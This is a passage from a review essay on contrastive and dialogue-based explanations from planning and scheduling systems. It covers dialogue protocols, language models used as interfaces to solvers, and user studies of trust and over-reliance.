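| After the first question | Tom must pick it up instead of leaving | Tom picks it up and puts it straight back down, and Jerry delivers it | 23.5 |
| After the second question | Tom must unload it at shelf 1 | Tom goes to shelf 1, comes back for it and delivers it | 21.5 |

The first hypothetical plan does what the user asked but doesn't achieve what the user intended, so the user needs to ask a second question. Cashmore and colleagues present this question as a further constraint on the first hypothetical plan. But the plan they print no longer satisfies the first constraint, because Tom again leaves shelf 6 without the pallet. The extra 1.5 units of time therefore come from having Tom deliver the pallet, not from having him pick it up before leaving.

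Neither plan shows why Tom originally left the pallet behind. A robot can unload a pallet only onto a scanned shelf, and it can't scan while holding a pallet. No robot had scanned shelf 1, so Tom couldn't have unloaded the pallet after taking it straight there. The user could work this out from Tom's round trip in the last plan, but it would be much easier if the software reported the condition that failed. Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not show how the actions in a plan depend on one another.

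The user's questions form a tree with the original plan at the root. Each question adds a branch that leads to a new hypothetical plan. A user who doesn't like the result of a series of questions can return to any earlier plan and ask something else. The software then has to determine which of the earlier constraints still apply.

The system should keep the constraint from an earlier question if the next question refines the same alternative. In the nurse scheduler, the manager learned that if Howard had the day shift on February 8, Yanni would have to work that night. If the manager then asks whether someone else could work the night shift, Howard has to keep the day shift or the question makes no sense.

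The system should drop the constraint when the manager turns to another matter. If Howard's day shift were still in force when the manager asked about Zelda's Saturday off, the answer might include Yanni's night shift, which has nothing to do with Zelda. The system should also drop a constraint if a later question shows that it was only a means to an end. Tom's user probably cared about who delivered the pallet, and in that case it made sense to stop requiring Tom to pick it up immediately.

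Some constraints, such as keeping one truck in reserve, are requirements the planner should have had from the start. These belong in the original problem so that they apply to every later question.

Software can't reliably determine which case applies, so it should list the constraints in force and let the user remove them. It should also make clear which plans it is comparing. For example, Tom's delivery saves 2 units of time compared with the first hypothetical plan but is still slower than the original. A user deciding whether to change the plan needs the comparison with the original.

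### Rules for an explanatory dialogue

Other researchers have written protocols for explanatory conversations that don't depend on how the system reasons. A protocol lists the moves each side may make and the replies each move allows, so that a program can track what is still unresolved.

The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished arguments, explanations and clarifications, which are easy to mix up in practice. An argument is meant to prove a disputed claim, an explanation to help someone understand an event, and a clarification to deal with a misunderstood message (summarized in Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, *Beyond one-shot explanations*, 2025). "But the lock is off" calls for an argument, "Why does the lock matter?" for an explanation, and "What's a maintenance lock?" for a clarification.

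In Walton's protocol, the explainer states something that both sides accept as true, and the listener asks for an explanation. The explainer offers one or admits that they can't. The listener can then ask for more or indicate that they understand. Walton added a closing stage, called an examination dialogue, to test the listener's understanding. For example, the pump controller might ask the operator what the controller would do if the lock came off. This could be useful in training, but few operators would want to be tested during an alarm.

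*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) extends Walton's protocol. In the extended protocol, the listener can reject an explanation as a whole or pick out one statement in it, and either side can return to an earlier point. The program keeps a list of the statements that the listener has asked to have explained and has not yet said they understand. The dialogue succeeds if the list is empty at the end.

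The list also prevents circular explanations, since the explainer may not use a statement that is still on it. This would have prevented s(CASP)'s circular answer about the donkey, which used the sale to explain why the donkey was not a musician, and vice versa.

A listener who doubts part of an explanation can switch to arguing about it and return to the explanation afterwards. In one example, an explanation of why coal is black depends on the earth being more than a million years old. The listener demands evidence for this, the explainer gives two arguments, and the listener concedes. If the explainer wins such a dispute, the protocol removes the disputed statement from the list of things not yet understood. This is questionable, because an operator may concede that the lock is on without understanding why it matters.

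Arioua and Croitoru prove that every dialogue ends if the explainer has finitely many explanations and each contains finitely many statements. In the worst case, though, the number of moves grows exponentially with the length of the longest chain of reasons. The proof also relies on a rule that listeners can't take back a claim to have understood. They concede that people sometimes mistakenly think they understand, but leave this case out for simplicity. An operator who later realizes they misread an answer would need a way to reopen the question.

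*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a protocol based on transcripts of 398 explanatory dialogues, unlike the previous two protocols, which did not come from observing actual conversations. The transcripts included journalists' interviews, supreme court hearings, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and chatbot conversations. The researchers labelled each part of a dialogue by its function, then built the protocol from the patterns.

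In this protocol, a dialogue can begin with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer can ask for clarification before answering, and the other person can acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or start an argument. Arguments were common in most of the conversations between people but rare in those with chatbots, so an operator might need encouragement before disputing a system's answer.

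| Protocol | What the listener can do after an explanation | How it tests understanding | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walton | Ask for more or acknowledge it | A separate examination dialogue | After the closing stage |
| Arioua and Croitoru | Accept it, reject it, question one part, go back or argue | It checks whether the list of unresolved statements is empty | When the listener understands the main statement or the explainer cannot explain it |
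| Madumal and colleagues | Acknowledge it, ask a follow-up or argue | It relies on the listener's acknowledgement | After an explanation, an acknowledgement or an argument |

In five of the six kinds of dialogue that Madumal and colleagues studied, the most common ending was an explanation with no response. Under Arioua and Croitoru's rule, such a dialogue would usually count as a failure, because the listener had not acknowledged the last answer. That seems too strict for ordinary conversation, where people often move on without responding. But a system can't assume that silence means understanding, because a pump operator who stops asking may have understood the answer, given up, or gone to check the lock in person.

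Madumal and colleagues tested their protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. Software predicted where an opponent would build, based partly on where the opponent was looking. A hidden researcher turned the predictions into chat messages and explained them, following the protocol. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, players broke its rules by not waiting their turn, for example by asking a follow-up and starting an argument before getting a reply.

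This suggests that the protocol allows for most of what people want to do in such a conversation. The experiment did not measure whether participants understood the explanations. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the protocol, lists as a key limitation the inability to judge whether an explanation worked.

### What listeners ask, and what systems can answer

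Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues (2024), in *Explain with, rather than explain to*, studied the listener's side more closely. They analysed 20 conversations in which one adult told another about unfamiliar tools, foods, animals and musical instruments. Each pair talked about the objects twice, once with the objects in front of them and once without. The listeners knew they would have to recognize the objects' names afterwards.

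Listeners asked between 9 and 73 questions about the unfamiliar objects, with an average of 29. Most were about an object's name or facts about it, such as where an animal lives. Listeners asked an average of 2.95 questions about what an object does or how to use it when they could see it, and 1.05 when they could not. In the test, they decided whether a name matched a picture and were right 80% of the time on average.

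Listeners who asked more about names while the object was present did better on the test (a correlation of .60). When the object was absent, listeners asked about names just as often, but the correlation was weaker (.35) and not statistically significant. Fisher and colleagues think that hearing a name while looking at the object makes the two easier to connect. However, the study had only 20 listeners, and the more motivated ones may have both asked more and remembered more. It also tested only names, a small part of what an operator needs to understand.

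Still, the result suggests a simple way to explain unknown terms better. If an operator asks what the bypass is, the interface could define it and highlight it on a diagram of the plant. The number of questions also varied widely, which is a reason not to design for a typical operator who asks two or three.

Mindlin and colleagues reviewed what dialogue systems for explaining AI could do as of February 2023. Their search found 1,339 records, which they narrowed down to 15 studies. Many of these explained learned models, but a few covered planners and robots, including RADAR-X. Twelve of the systems handled "why" questions and only four handled "why not". Only three used the longer history of the conversation to interpret a new question, although the Explainable Expert Systems planner had kept such a history more than 30 years earlier. The systems rarely had a stated goal for the dialogue,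 and none could check whether it had reached one. (The review predates most work that uses language models for this.)

None of the systems could detect a false assumption in a question, either. Suppose an operator asks, "Why did you shut the pump when the bypass was free?" The usual answer, that the bypass was locked, contradicts the assumption, but an operator in a hurry may not realize it. A rule-based system could compare the question's assumptions with its knowledge base before answering, and begin by pointing out the disagreement: "My records show the bypass as locked. Is that wrong?" If the operator confirms that it is locked, the system can continue its explanation. Otherwise, that record needs to be checked before the system explains anything else.

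## Language models as the interface to a reasoning system

A language model can let an operator question a pump controller in ordinary language, while the explanation still comes from the rules that led the controller to act. After the controller shuts a pump, for example, the operator might type, "Couldn't you have bled it off through the side pipe?" The controller's rules contain nothing called a side pipe, so the language model translates the sentence into a question the controller can handle, which is why it shut the pump rather than opening the bypass. The controller's own software determines that the reason was the maintenance lock, and the language model turns that result into a reply.

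### Why the solver still matters

It would be simpler to have a language model write the whole explanation from the rules and the proposal. The objection from Fouilhé and colleagues, whose conversational planner divides the work as above, that language models can't plan complex tasks reliably is out of date, and one of the papers they cite for it now reports the opposite. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models and three leading conventional planners on 360 new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and the older GPT-4.1 solved only 20. In a test from *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 hard problems in each of two domains, while neither of two conventional planners solved more than 31 in either domain within five minutes.

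Both tests asked for a plan, which a program can check by following it step by step. But the answer to a why-not question is often that no plan can include the foil, or that including it would make the plan worse. A solver can confirm this if it rules out every possibility, but checking a single plan is not enough.

Another argument, which holds however well language models plan, is that an explanation should come from the process that chose the action. *Moxia* (2026), which describes a system for solving mathematical problems, points out that when one model produces both an answer and an explanation, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the model followed the steps it describes. Moxia's solving routines therefore record each step as they carry it out, and the software builds the explanation from that record.

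Language models' explanations of their own decisions can be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior, and for the best models this corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But in a pump interface, the controller chose to shut the pump, and a language model without access to the controller's reasoning could only guess why.

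A language model's guess about why a system made a choice can be wrong even when it sounds sensible. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans university degrees. One plan put the course Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. When the researchers asked a language model why the course wasn't in semester 3, it replied that moving it there would break the prerequisites of later courses. The question implied that there was a reason, but semester 3 would have been just as good.

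### From the user's words to the solver and back

Fouilhé and colleagues' planner has four language components. Each is a copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, with its own instructions and examples:

- The **question suggester** offers one to three questions as buttons, based on the current goals and the conversation so far.
- The **question translator** identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns.
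- The **goal translator** turns a new goal into a logical formula. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), meaning that at every moment the child is not at the store.
- The **explanation translator** puts the solver's conflicts and corrections (the sets of goals that clash, and the sets whose removal would help) into words.

The planner handles six types of question, which the researchers collected from the future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company:

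| Situation | Question | What the solver provides |
|---|---|---|
| The required goals can't all be met | Why is this impossible? | The conflicts among the required goals |
| The required goals can't all be met | How can I make it possible? | The corrections |
| A plan exists but misses a goal | Why isn't this goal met? | The goals in the plan that clash with it |
| A plan exists but misses a goal | What if I require it? | The same goals, presented as what the plan would lose |
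| A plan exists but misses a goal | Can I have it? | The same information, reduced to yes or no |
| A plan exists but misses a goal | How can I have it? | The goals to give up |

The answer to the yes-or-no question is easy to misread. Suppose the family's plan includes shopping and the sports match, and a parent asks, "Can we cook dinner?" The formal answer is no, because the software treats everything already in the plan as fixed. A parent who heard only "no" might drop the idea, even though the family could cook dinner if they skipped the match. The explanation translator also receives the corrections, so it can mention that option.

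A question can take four routes through the system:

1. If it concerns goals the system already knows, it goes to the solver, and the explanation translator words the result.
2. If it mentions a new goal, the goal translator writes the formula first.
3. If it doesn't need the solver, as with "Which questions can I ask?", the question translator answers it directly. Unclear messages also take this route.
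4. If it looks like a follow-up to an earlier explanation, the explanation translator answers from the conflicts and corrections it already has.

On the first two routes, but not the other two, the interface shows its interpretation of the question before it gives the answer.

The follow-up route saves time but leaves some of the reasoning to the language model. In one example in its instructions, the user has just seen five conflicts and asks which would remain if the parent didn't cook lunch. The explanation translator has to remove the three conflicts that involve lunch and report the other two. This is simple with five conflicts but much harder with 50, and the solver doesn't check the result.

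### What happened when people used it

The researchers recruited 131 people online to plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals, each an activity worth one to three points, and hundreds of conflicts. The activities were worth 37 points in total, but the best workable combination scored 27. Participants had 15 minutes and earned a bonus for getting close to 27. One group could type questions or click on suggestions, while the other chose questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates.

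| Result | Conversation (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who found a best plan | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people in the conversation group rated their interface as significantly more helpful for improving the plan and for making the task easier.

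They asked half as many questions as the template group but received more information, because a single question could trigger several solver queries. One popular suggestion, for example, was to ask whether any other goals would fit, which makes the solver check every remaining goal. On average, their 11.4 questions amounted to 41.7 solver queries. The two groups did about equally well.

In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of .33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that conversation helps the people who use it most. If the pattern arose only because more motivated people asked more questions and planned better, it would probably have appeared in the template group too. All the participants were lay people working on a single task, so the study doesn't show what an experienced operator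 would gain.

### When the software misreads the question

The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the question translator had handled 91 correctly. The error rate may be higher for questions people write themselves, because 61.7% of all the questions came from the suggestion buttons. If the same percentage of the sample came from the buttons and all nine errors were in typed questions, the translator would have mishandled nearly a quarter of the typed questions.

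Most of the errors were in choosing the route. Sometimes the translator asked for an unnecessary clarification, which only delays the answer. A more serious error was treating a question as a follow-up when it should have consulted the solver. Suppose the pump operator has heard about the lock and asks, "What if the lock comes off?" A language model could infer from the earlier explanation that the controller would open the bypass. But if the valve has failed in the meantime, that answer is wrong, and only running the rules again would reveal the error.

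A wrong translation can also produce a valid formal question. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out that a solver's success is relative to the formal version it receives, not to what the person meant. Suppose the plant has two pumps, each with its own bypass. The operator asks about the second bypass, but the language model translates this into a question about the first. The solver correctly finds that nothing blocks the first bypass. If the reply is just "The bypass is available", the operator may open the second one while a technician is working on it.

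Showing the interpreted question helps if it names the equipment and the operator reads it. *TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), a system for scheduling university courses, also requires the user to confirm the interpretation. The system extracts the courses and semesters from a question, along with whether the user wants each course included or left out, and starts the solver only after the user agrees. This adds a click to every question, and people may get used to clicking without reading. A pump interface could ask for confirmation only when the answer might lead someone to operate equipment.

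The goal translator carries a similar risk, because an error there changes what the solver plans for. The study provides no evidence about this risk, since the researchers switched the translator off to give everyone the same task.

### When the wording changes the answer

Even with the right question and a correct result, the explanation translator's summary can be wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues left the correctness of these summaries outside the scope of their paper. This is the main gap in their evidence, because when a task has hundreds of conflicts, the translator has to select and condense them.

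A single word can make an answer false. Suppose the family's plan contains only shopping, and a parent asks what else would fit. The solver checks each goal separately and finds that dinner and the match each fit, but the plan can't include both. The answer "You can add dinner or the match" is correct, but it would be false with "and" in place of "or".

A language model may also add information that the solver did not return. If the pump's solver returns only that the lock is on, the reply might be, "The bypass is locked for maintenance, which should finish shortly." The controller has no information about when the work will finish. An operator who believes the reply may leave the production line stopped and wait, when the technician could have told them by phone that the job would take all day.

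*Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) includes a language model's explanation with an error in an intermediate step. In Hitori, the player shades squares on a grid of numbers. No number may appear twice unshaded in a row or column, and shaded squares may not share an edge. The solver proves that one square must stay unshaded, because shading it would force two adjacent squares elsewhere to be shaded. The language model's explanation reaches the same conclusion, but it says in one line that the second of these adjacent squares must remain unshaded and treats it as shaded in the next. Someone who compared only the conclusion with the solver's result would miss the error.

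Vasileiou and Yeoh compared their system, TRACE-CS, with GPT-4.1 alone. In TRACE-CS, a solver finds a minimal set of constraints that explains the schedule, and GPT-4.1 combines ready-made English sentences for them into a reply. On 550 questions, TRACE-CS gave correct explanations every time, while GPT-4.1 alone was correct 54.1% of the time. TRACE-CS's answers were about half as long (82 words compared with 159) but took 14.7 seconds instead of 4.3. The researchers judged correctness themselves and did not test the system with users. They expected newer models to narrow the gap, which seems likely given how poorly GPT-4.1 did in Corrêa and colleagues' planning test.

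### Getting all the reasons into the reply

An explanation can be correct as far as it goes and still omit the decisive reason. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their method turns the user's alternative into a constraint and adds a second requirement, that the new solution be at least as good as the original. The solver then looks for a minimal set of constraints that clash, with three possible results:

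- If nothing clashes, the user's alternative is just as good.
- If there is a clash that doesn't involve the second requirement, the alternative is impossible.
- If the clash does involve that requirement, the alternative is possible but worse.

The nurse scheduler lacked this check, which can be quick. On a set of standard project-scheduling problems, the median time was 3.3 seconds to find the clash and 31.2 seconds to find the original schedule.

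In the degree example, the student asks why Programming Fundamentals can't be in semester 4, which is in spring. The course has to come before two others that run only in spring. The student needs one of those two before Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory and runs only in autumn. Taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 would delay both spring courses until semester 6, the last of the degree, leaving no autumn for Operating Systems Programming.

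The solver's answer contains eight reasons. When GPT-4o received them as a plain list, its response included three and left out Operating Systems Programming, the course that makes semester 4 too late. It also replaced the rules about seasons with a vague remark that university rules may restrict when students can take certain subjects. When the researchers gave it the same reasons as a graph, with links between any two that concerned the same scheduling decision, its response included all eight.

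| Type of problem | Reasons mentioned, from a list | Reasons mentioned, from a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Degree plans | 64% | 84% |
| Project schedules | 69% | 85% |

With fewer than five reasons, the list worked about as well as the graph. Lera-Leri and colleagues say TRACE-CS uses the list method, so its longer explanations may also have gaps. Vasileiou and Yeoh don't report how many of the solver's reasons reached the reader.

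If the reply omits any reason from a minimal set, the rest no longer prove that the alternative fails. Omitting an obvious one, such as the rule that nobody takes a course twice, does no harm. But an average of 84% doesn't show whether the omitted reasons were obvious or decisive, and it doesn't count reasons the model invented.

### Checking the reply before the operator sees it

The surest way to keep an explanation's wording accurate is to generate it without a language model. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. One of its examples is a court case about who owned a baseball. The engine determines which conclusions to accept, and templates turn its reasoning into sentences of the form "if this, then normally that". Users can therefore read the basic explanation without using a language model.

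The language model has two other jobs, each with its own checks. When it answers a question about the case documents, the software compares every quotation with the source and returns a faulty draft to the model once. If the second draft fails, the user gets a short notice instead of an answer. When the model translates a new rule from plain English, the software rejects references to things that don't exist, and the user must approve the result in both English and formal notation. The researchers allow a model into the service only if it passes every test in repeated runs, including tests of whether it reports the engine's conclusions correctly.

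These checks are the strictest of any system here, but the software verifies the quotations in each answer and not the sentences around them. A model that passed the tests could therefore still misreport a conclusion later.

*Evolving Explanations* (2026) describes a way to check the wording of explanations of mathematical formulas that software has fitted to data. One language model explains a formula in words, a second tries to rebuild the formula from the explanation alone, and a program compares the two formulas numerically. The same method could work for explanations of conflicting goals. A second model would list the goals that the reply presents as conflicting, and a program would compare that list with the solver's. This should catch a missing goal or an "and" in place of an "or". It would probably miss the invented promise that maintenance will finish shortly, because nothing in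 the solver's result corresponds to it.

For the pump, a template could state the reason: "The controller shut the pump rather than opening the bypass because the maintenance lock is on." With only a few rules, the builders could write every such sentence in advance. The language model would still interpret the operator's questions and could define unfamiliar terms, but the system would use the rules to answer any question about what would happen under other conditions. A degree planner with hundreds of possible combinations of reasons would need more help from the language model, but a student has time to question a doubtful answer before enrolling.

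## What experiments show about the effect on people

A student who has read a clear explanation of their degree plan may feel that they understand it, but still have no idea what would happen if they failed a course. Researchers who ask the student how clear the explanation was will therefore get a different result from those who test what the student learned. Experiments on explanations measure at least seven outcomes:

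| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | What it means for the pump operator |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ask people which explanation they like better | The operator would rather read one sentence than the whole trace |
| Felt understanding | Ask people how well they understand the system | The operator thinks they know when the controller opens the bypass |
| Tested understanding | Ask people to predict what the system will do | The operator correctly predicts what happens once the lock is off |
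| Trust | Ask people how much they trust the system | The operator feels confident in the controller |
| Trust that tracks correctness | Compare how often people follow good and bad advice | The operator accepts a justified shutdown but objects if the lock's entry is out of date |
| Decision quality | Count the right decisions | The line stops only when it has to |
| Skill kept afterwards | Test people without the system | The operator makes the right choice when the controller is offline |

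Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance. People's preferences, trust and sense of understanding are the easiest outcomes to measure, because they need only a questionnaire. The nurse-scheduling survey collected only opinions of this kind, whereas the conversational planning study also scored the plans people made.

### Early comparisons of "why" and "why not"

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared explanations of why a system did something with explanations of why it didn't do something else. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2009 study found that rule-based explanations helped people understand the system, and that "why" explanations helped more than "why not" explanations. But a "why not" explanation may cover only the foil, like MYCIN's answer about streptococcus, so the result doesn't settle how well people learn from an answer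 that compares the foil with the action.

In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues compared contrastive explanations with plain "why" explanations for self-driving cars. Winikoff reports that people who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This is plausible, because blame depends partly on what else the car could have done. A contrastive explanation may therefore help an operator investigate a past shutdown even if it doesn't help them predict the next one.

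### Trust in a pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff tested explanations from his goal-tree method on people he recruited online. Of 161 respondents, he excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and 27 who gave inconsistent answers to a short and a long set of trust questions. The remaining 104 were in three groups of about 35, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

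All three groups read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, with three scenarios for each. In one scenario, the robot has put the ingredients in a bowl but has no mixer, so it mixes them by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

After each scenario, participants rated their trust and said whether the system had done what it should. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their own understanding. Participants answered a longer set of trust questions after the third scenario for each system. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for all six scenarios and chose between them.

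| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (median, out of 5) | 3.5 compared with 3.0 |
| Trust in the drone (median, out of 5) | 3.67 compared with 3.17 |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of the six scenarios |
| Felt understanding | Higher in one scenario |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Preference | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, and no clear preference in two |

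The difference in trust was statistically significant for both systems, but the evidence is stronger for the robot (p = .009) than for the drone (p = .04). The drone's full explanations also seem to contain a mistake. In two of its three scenarios, they listed the task of guiding the responder as a reason, although the drone was delivering supplies. The contrastive explanations left this reason out, which may partly explain why people trusted them more.

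Excluding people with inconsistent trust answers is also risky when trust is the outcome, because an explanation could make someone's trust vary between scenarios. The result for felt understanding is weak too, because with six separate tests there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant even if the type of explanation makes no difference.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation at all. Without explanations, median trust was 3.33 for one system and 3.5 for the other, which is higher than with full explanations. (The paper appears to mix up the two systems in this passage, but the comparison holds either way.)

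In the spatula and charging-station scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less likely to think the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. These were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower confidence. People may also see nothing odd about an action until they read a list of reasons for it.

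Both systems acted sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was a good result. The experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a mistake. If the explanations only make people more trusting, they could do harm when the system is wrong. For example, if the system's entry for a lock is out of date, a pump operator who reads that the lock is on may accept the shutdown without checking.

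### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Van der Waa and colleagues tested contrastive explanations from a system that made mistakes. The system was a fictional adviser that followed simple rules to recommend a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had it. One group's explanations gave the threshold at which the advice would change. A second group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where the opposite advice had been right. A third group received only the advice.

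In the first experiment, 45 people saw the adviser handle 18 situations, then predicted its advice in 30 new ones and chose the factor they thought had decided that advice. People who had seen the thresholds identified the deciding factor more often, but neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice. People who had seen the thresholds also felt more strongly that they understood the adviser than people who had seen no explanations did, but this feeling did not correlate with correct predictions (r = −.007). Several participants wanted to know the reason behind a rule, which Clancey also found missing from MYCIN.

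The second experiment used 45 new participants and an adviser that was right only two thirds of the time. Some of the adviser's thresholds were too high. For example, the correct rules called for a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the adviser accounted for heat only above 31. An explanation could therefore describe the adviser's rule accurately even when the rule was wrong. During 18 practice rounds, participants learned whether each decision was correct, so they had a chance to discover where the adviser went wrong.

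People with either kind of explanation then followed the advice more often than people without one, but they did not make significantly better decisions. If the explanations had made people follow only the good advice more often, their decisions should have improved. But with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. The increase in following advice with threshold explanations was also barely significant (p = .049), and only after the researchers excluded one person who had followed the advice a third of the time.

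In Schneider and colleagues' rescue-planning study, the explanations helped people correct more errors and gave them something they could check, such as an ambulance's speed. The insulin adviser's thresholds were harder to judge because participants could compare them only with their memory of the practice rounds. For the pump, this suggests that an explanation should include when someone recorded the lock and how to confirm it.

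### Contrasting the advice with a likely mistake

Some explanations are meant to help people decide for themselves later. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an online test of this with 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented people such as Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities.

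The adviser recommends pilates. Its one-sided explanation lists everything in favor of pilates, including its intensity and that people can do it indoors in a group. In the contrastive explanation, the adviser tells the participant that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates is better for flexibility.

To find this contrast, the researchers used two scoring formulas. Each adds up how well an exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, with a weight for each item. One formula has weights from an expert's choices and the other has weights from the choices of lay people. The foil is the exercise with the highest lay score, leaving out the one the adviser recommends. For each item, the program then calculates:

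*expert's weight × (fit of the recommended exercise − fit of the foil)*

A positive result is a reason for the recommendation, and a negative result is a point in the foil's favor. The explanation omits items with a result of zero, and GPT-4 turns the rest into sentences.

Participants first answered five questions without help, then 14 with the kind of help their group received, then another five without help. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured what they had learned.

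| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the adviser when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 32% | Not applicable |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely lay choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the likely lay choice learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations. The gain was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The comparison with the group that had no adviser is less certain, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with an adviser but not from the group without one.

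The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. The difference between using the person's likely choice as the foil and using a random one was not significant (p = .09), perhaps because even a random exercise usually suited the person in some way. Using the participant's own answer as the foil did no better than predicting it, and it made people feel less competent and less free to choose. Telling people why their answer is worse than the adviser's may discourage them.

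Some people also benefited more than others. When the explanations used the likely lay choice as the foil, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

While they had the adviser, people given one-sided explanations got 58% of the answers right, and people shown the choice a layperson would likely make got 56%. Those with no adviser got about 30%. But the adviser was right 71% of the time, so people who copied every recommendation would have done better than the average participant in any group.

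When the adviser was wrong, people who had its help got 14% of the answers right, compared with 29% for people working alone. The contrastive explanations did not significantly reduce this over-reliance. In these cases the adviser recommended the mistake that lay people were most likely to make, and the foil was their next most likely mistake, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and could not point anyone to the right one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing what happens when the foil is better than the recommendation.

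An error that the system and the operator share may be the hardest to catch. Suppose the controller's entry for the lock is wrongly set to "off", and the controller opens the bypass, as the operator expected. The operator has no reason to ask a contrastive question, so even a perfect answer wouldn't help.

### What people like and what helps them

Studies of learned agents, which have no explicit rules to cite, have also found that people may dislike the explanations that help them most. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained three agents to drive a simulated car on a highway. The agents differed in how they prioritized speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes per agent and judged which of two things it prioritized more.

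The researchers used two kinds of explanation. One was a video of what happened after the agent's choice, alongside what would have happened if it had started with its second choice. The other was a bar chart of the benefits the agent expected. In a study with 115 people, each person saw only one type of material:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The scenes alone | 31% |
| The comparison video | 42% |
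| The bar chart | 45% |
| The video and the chart together | 64% |

In a second study, another 49 people tried the video, the chart and the combination. They again did best with the combination (63%), but 26 ranked it last and 28 ranked the video first. Participants always tried the combination last, so practice may have raised their scores with it, but the first study doesn't have that problem. In the first study, people who saw only the scenes had the lowest scores and gave the highest satisfaction ratings, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

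The video is like a planner's hypothetical plan, and the chart is like a list of the penalties behind a roster. People apparently needed to see both what the alternative would lead to and why the system rated it lower. Krarup and colleagues' side-by-side plans show the first but leave users to work out much of the second.

Understanding a system better doesn't always help people use it. In a study in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), counterfactual explanations helped people understand the strategies of game-playing agents, but participants were not satisfied with the explanations and became no better at choosing the right agent for a task. In a study in *ACTER* (2024), 60 people had to work out which of an agent's earlier actions had led to a crash and how to prevent it. During training, everyone saw which action to change, but only one group also saw what to do instead. The extra information didn't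 make people any better at diagnosing new crashes. *ACTER* notes that the task involved long chains of events, which may have made it difficult to connect an action to its outcome in any case.

Explanations can also make people less willing to follow a suggestion. *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, who used a virtual robot for two and a half to three months. The robot suggested tasks such as taking a quiz or watching a video about diabetes. Sometimes it explained the suggestion in terms of beliefs and goals, sometimes in terms of emotions, and sometimes not at all. The children followed suggestions more often when the robot gave no explanation.

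According to Winikoff, the researchers speculated that the explanations told the children things they already knew. An operator who has read about the maintenance lock every day for a month may also find the explanation annoying. Lower compliance is bad if a child skips a useful quiz, but good if an operator rejects a shutdown based on an outdated entry.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the foils. Winikoff's participants read about an action and an explanation without asking a question, so the researcher chose the foil and, as with the tossed pancake, it may not have been the one they had in mind. When an experiment doesn't state the foil, its results may therefore depend on how well the foil matches the reader's guess, as well as on how well contrastive explanations work.

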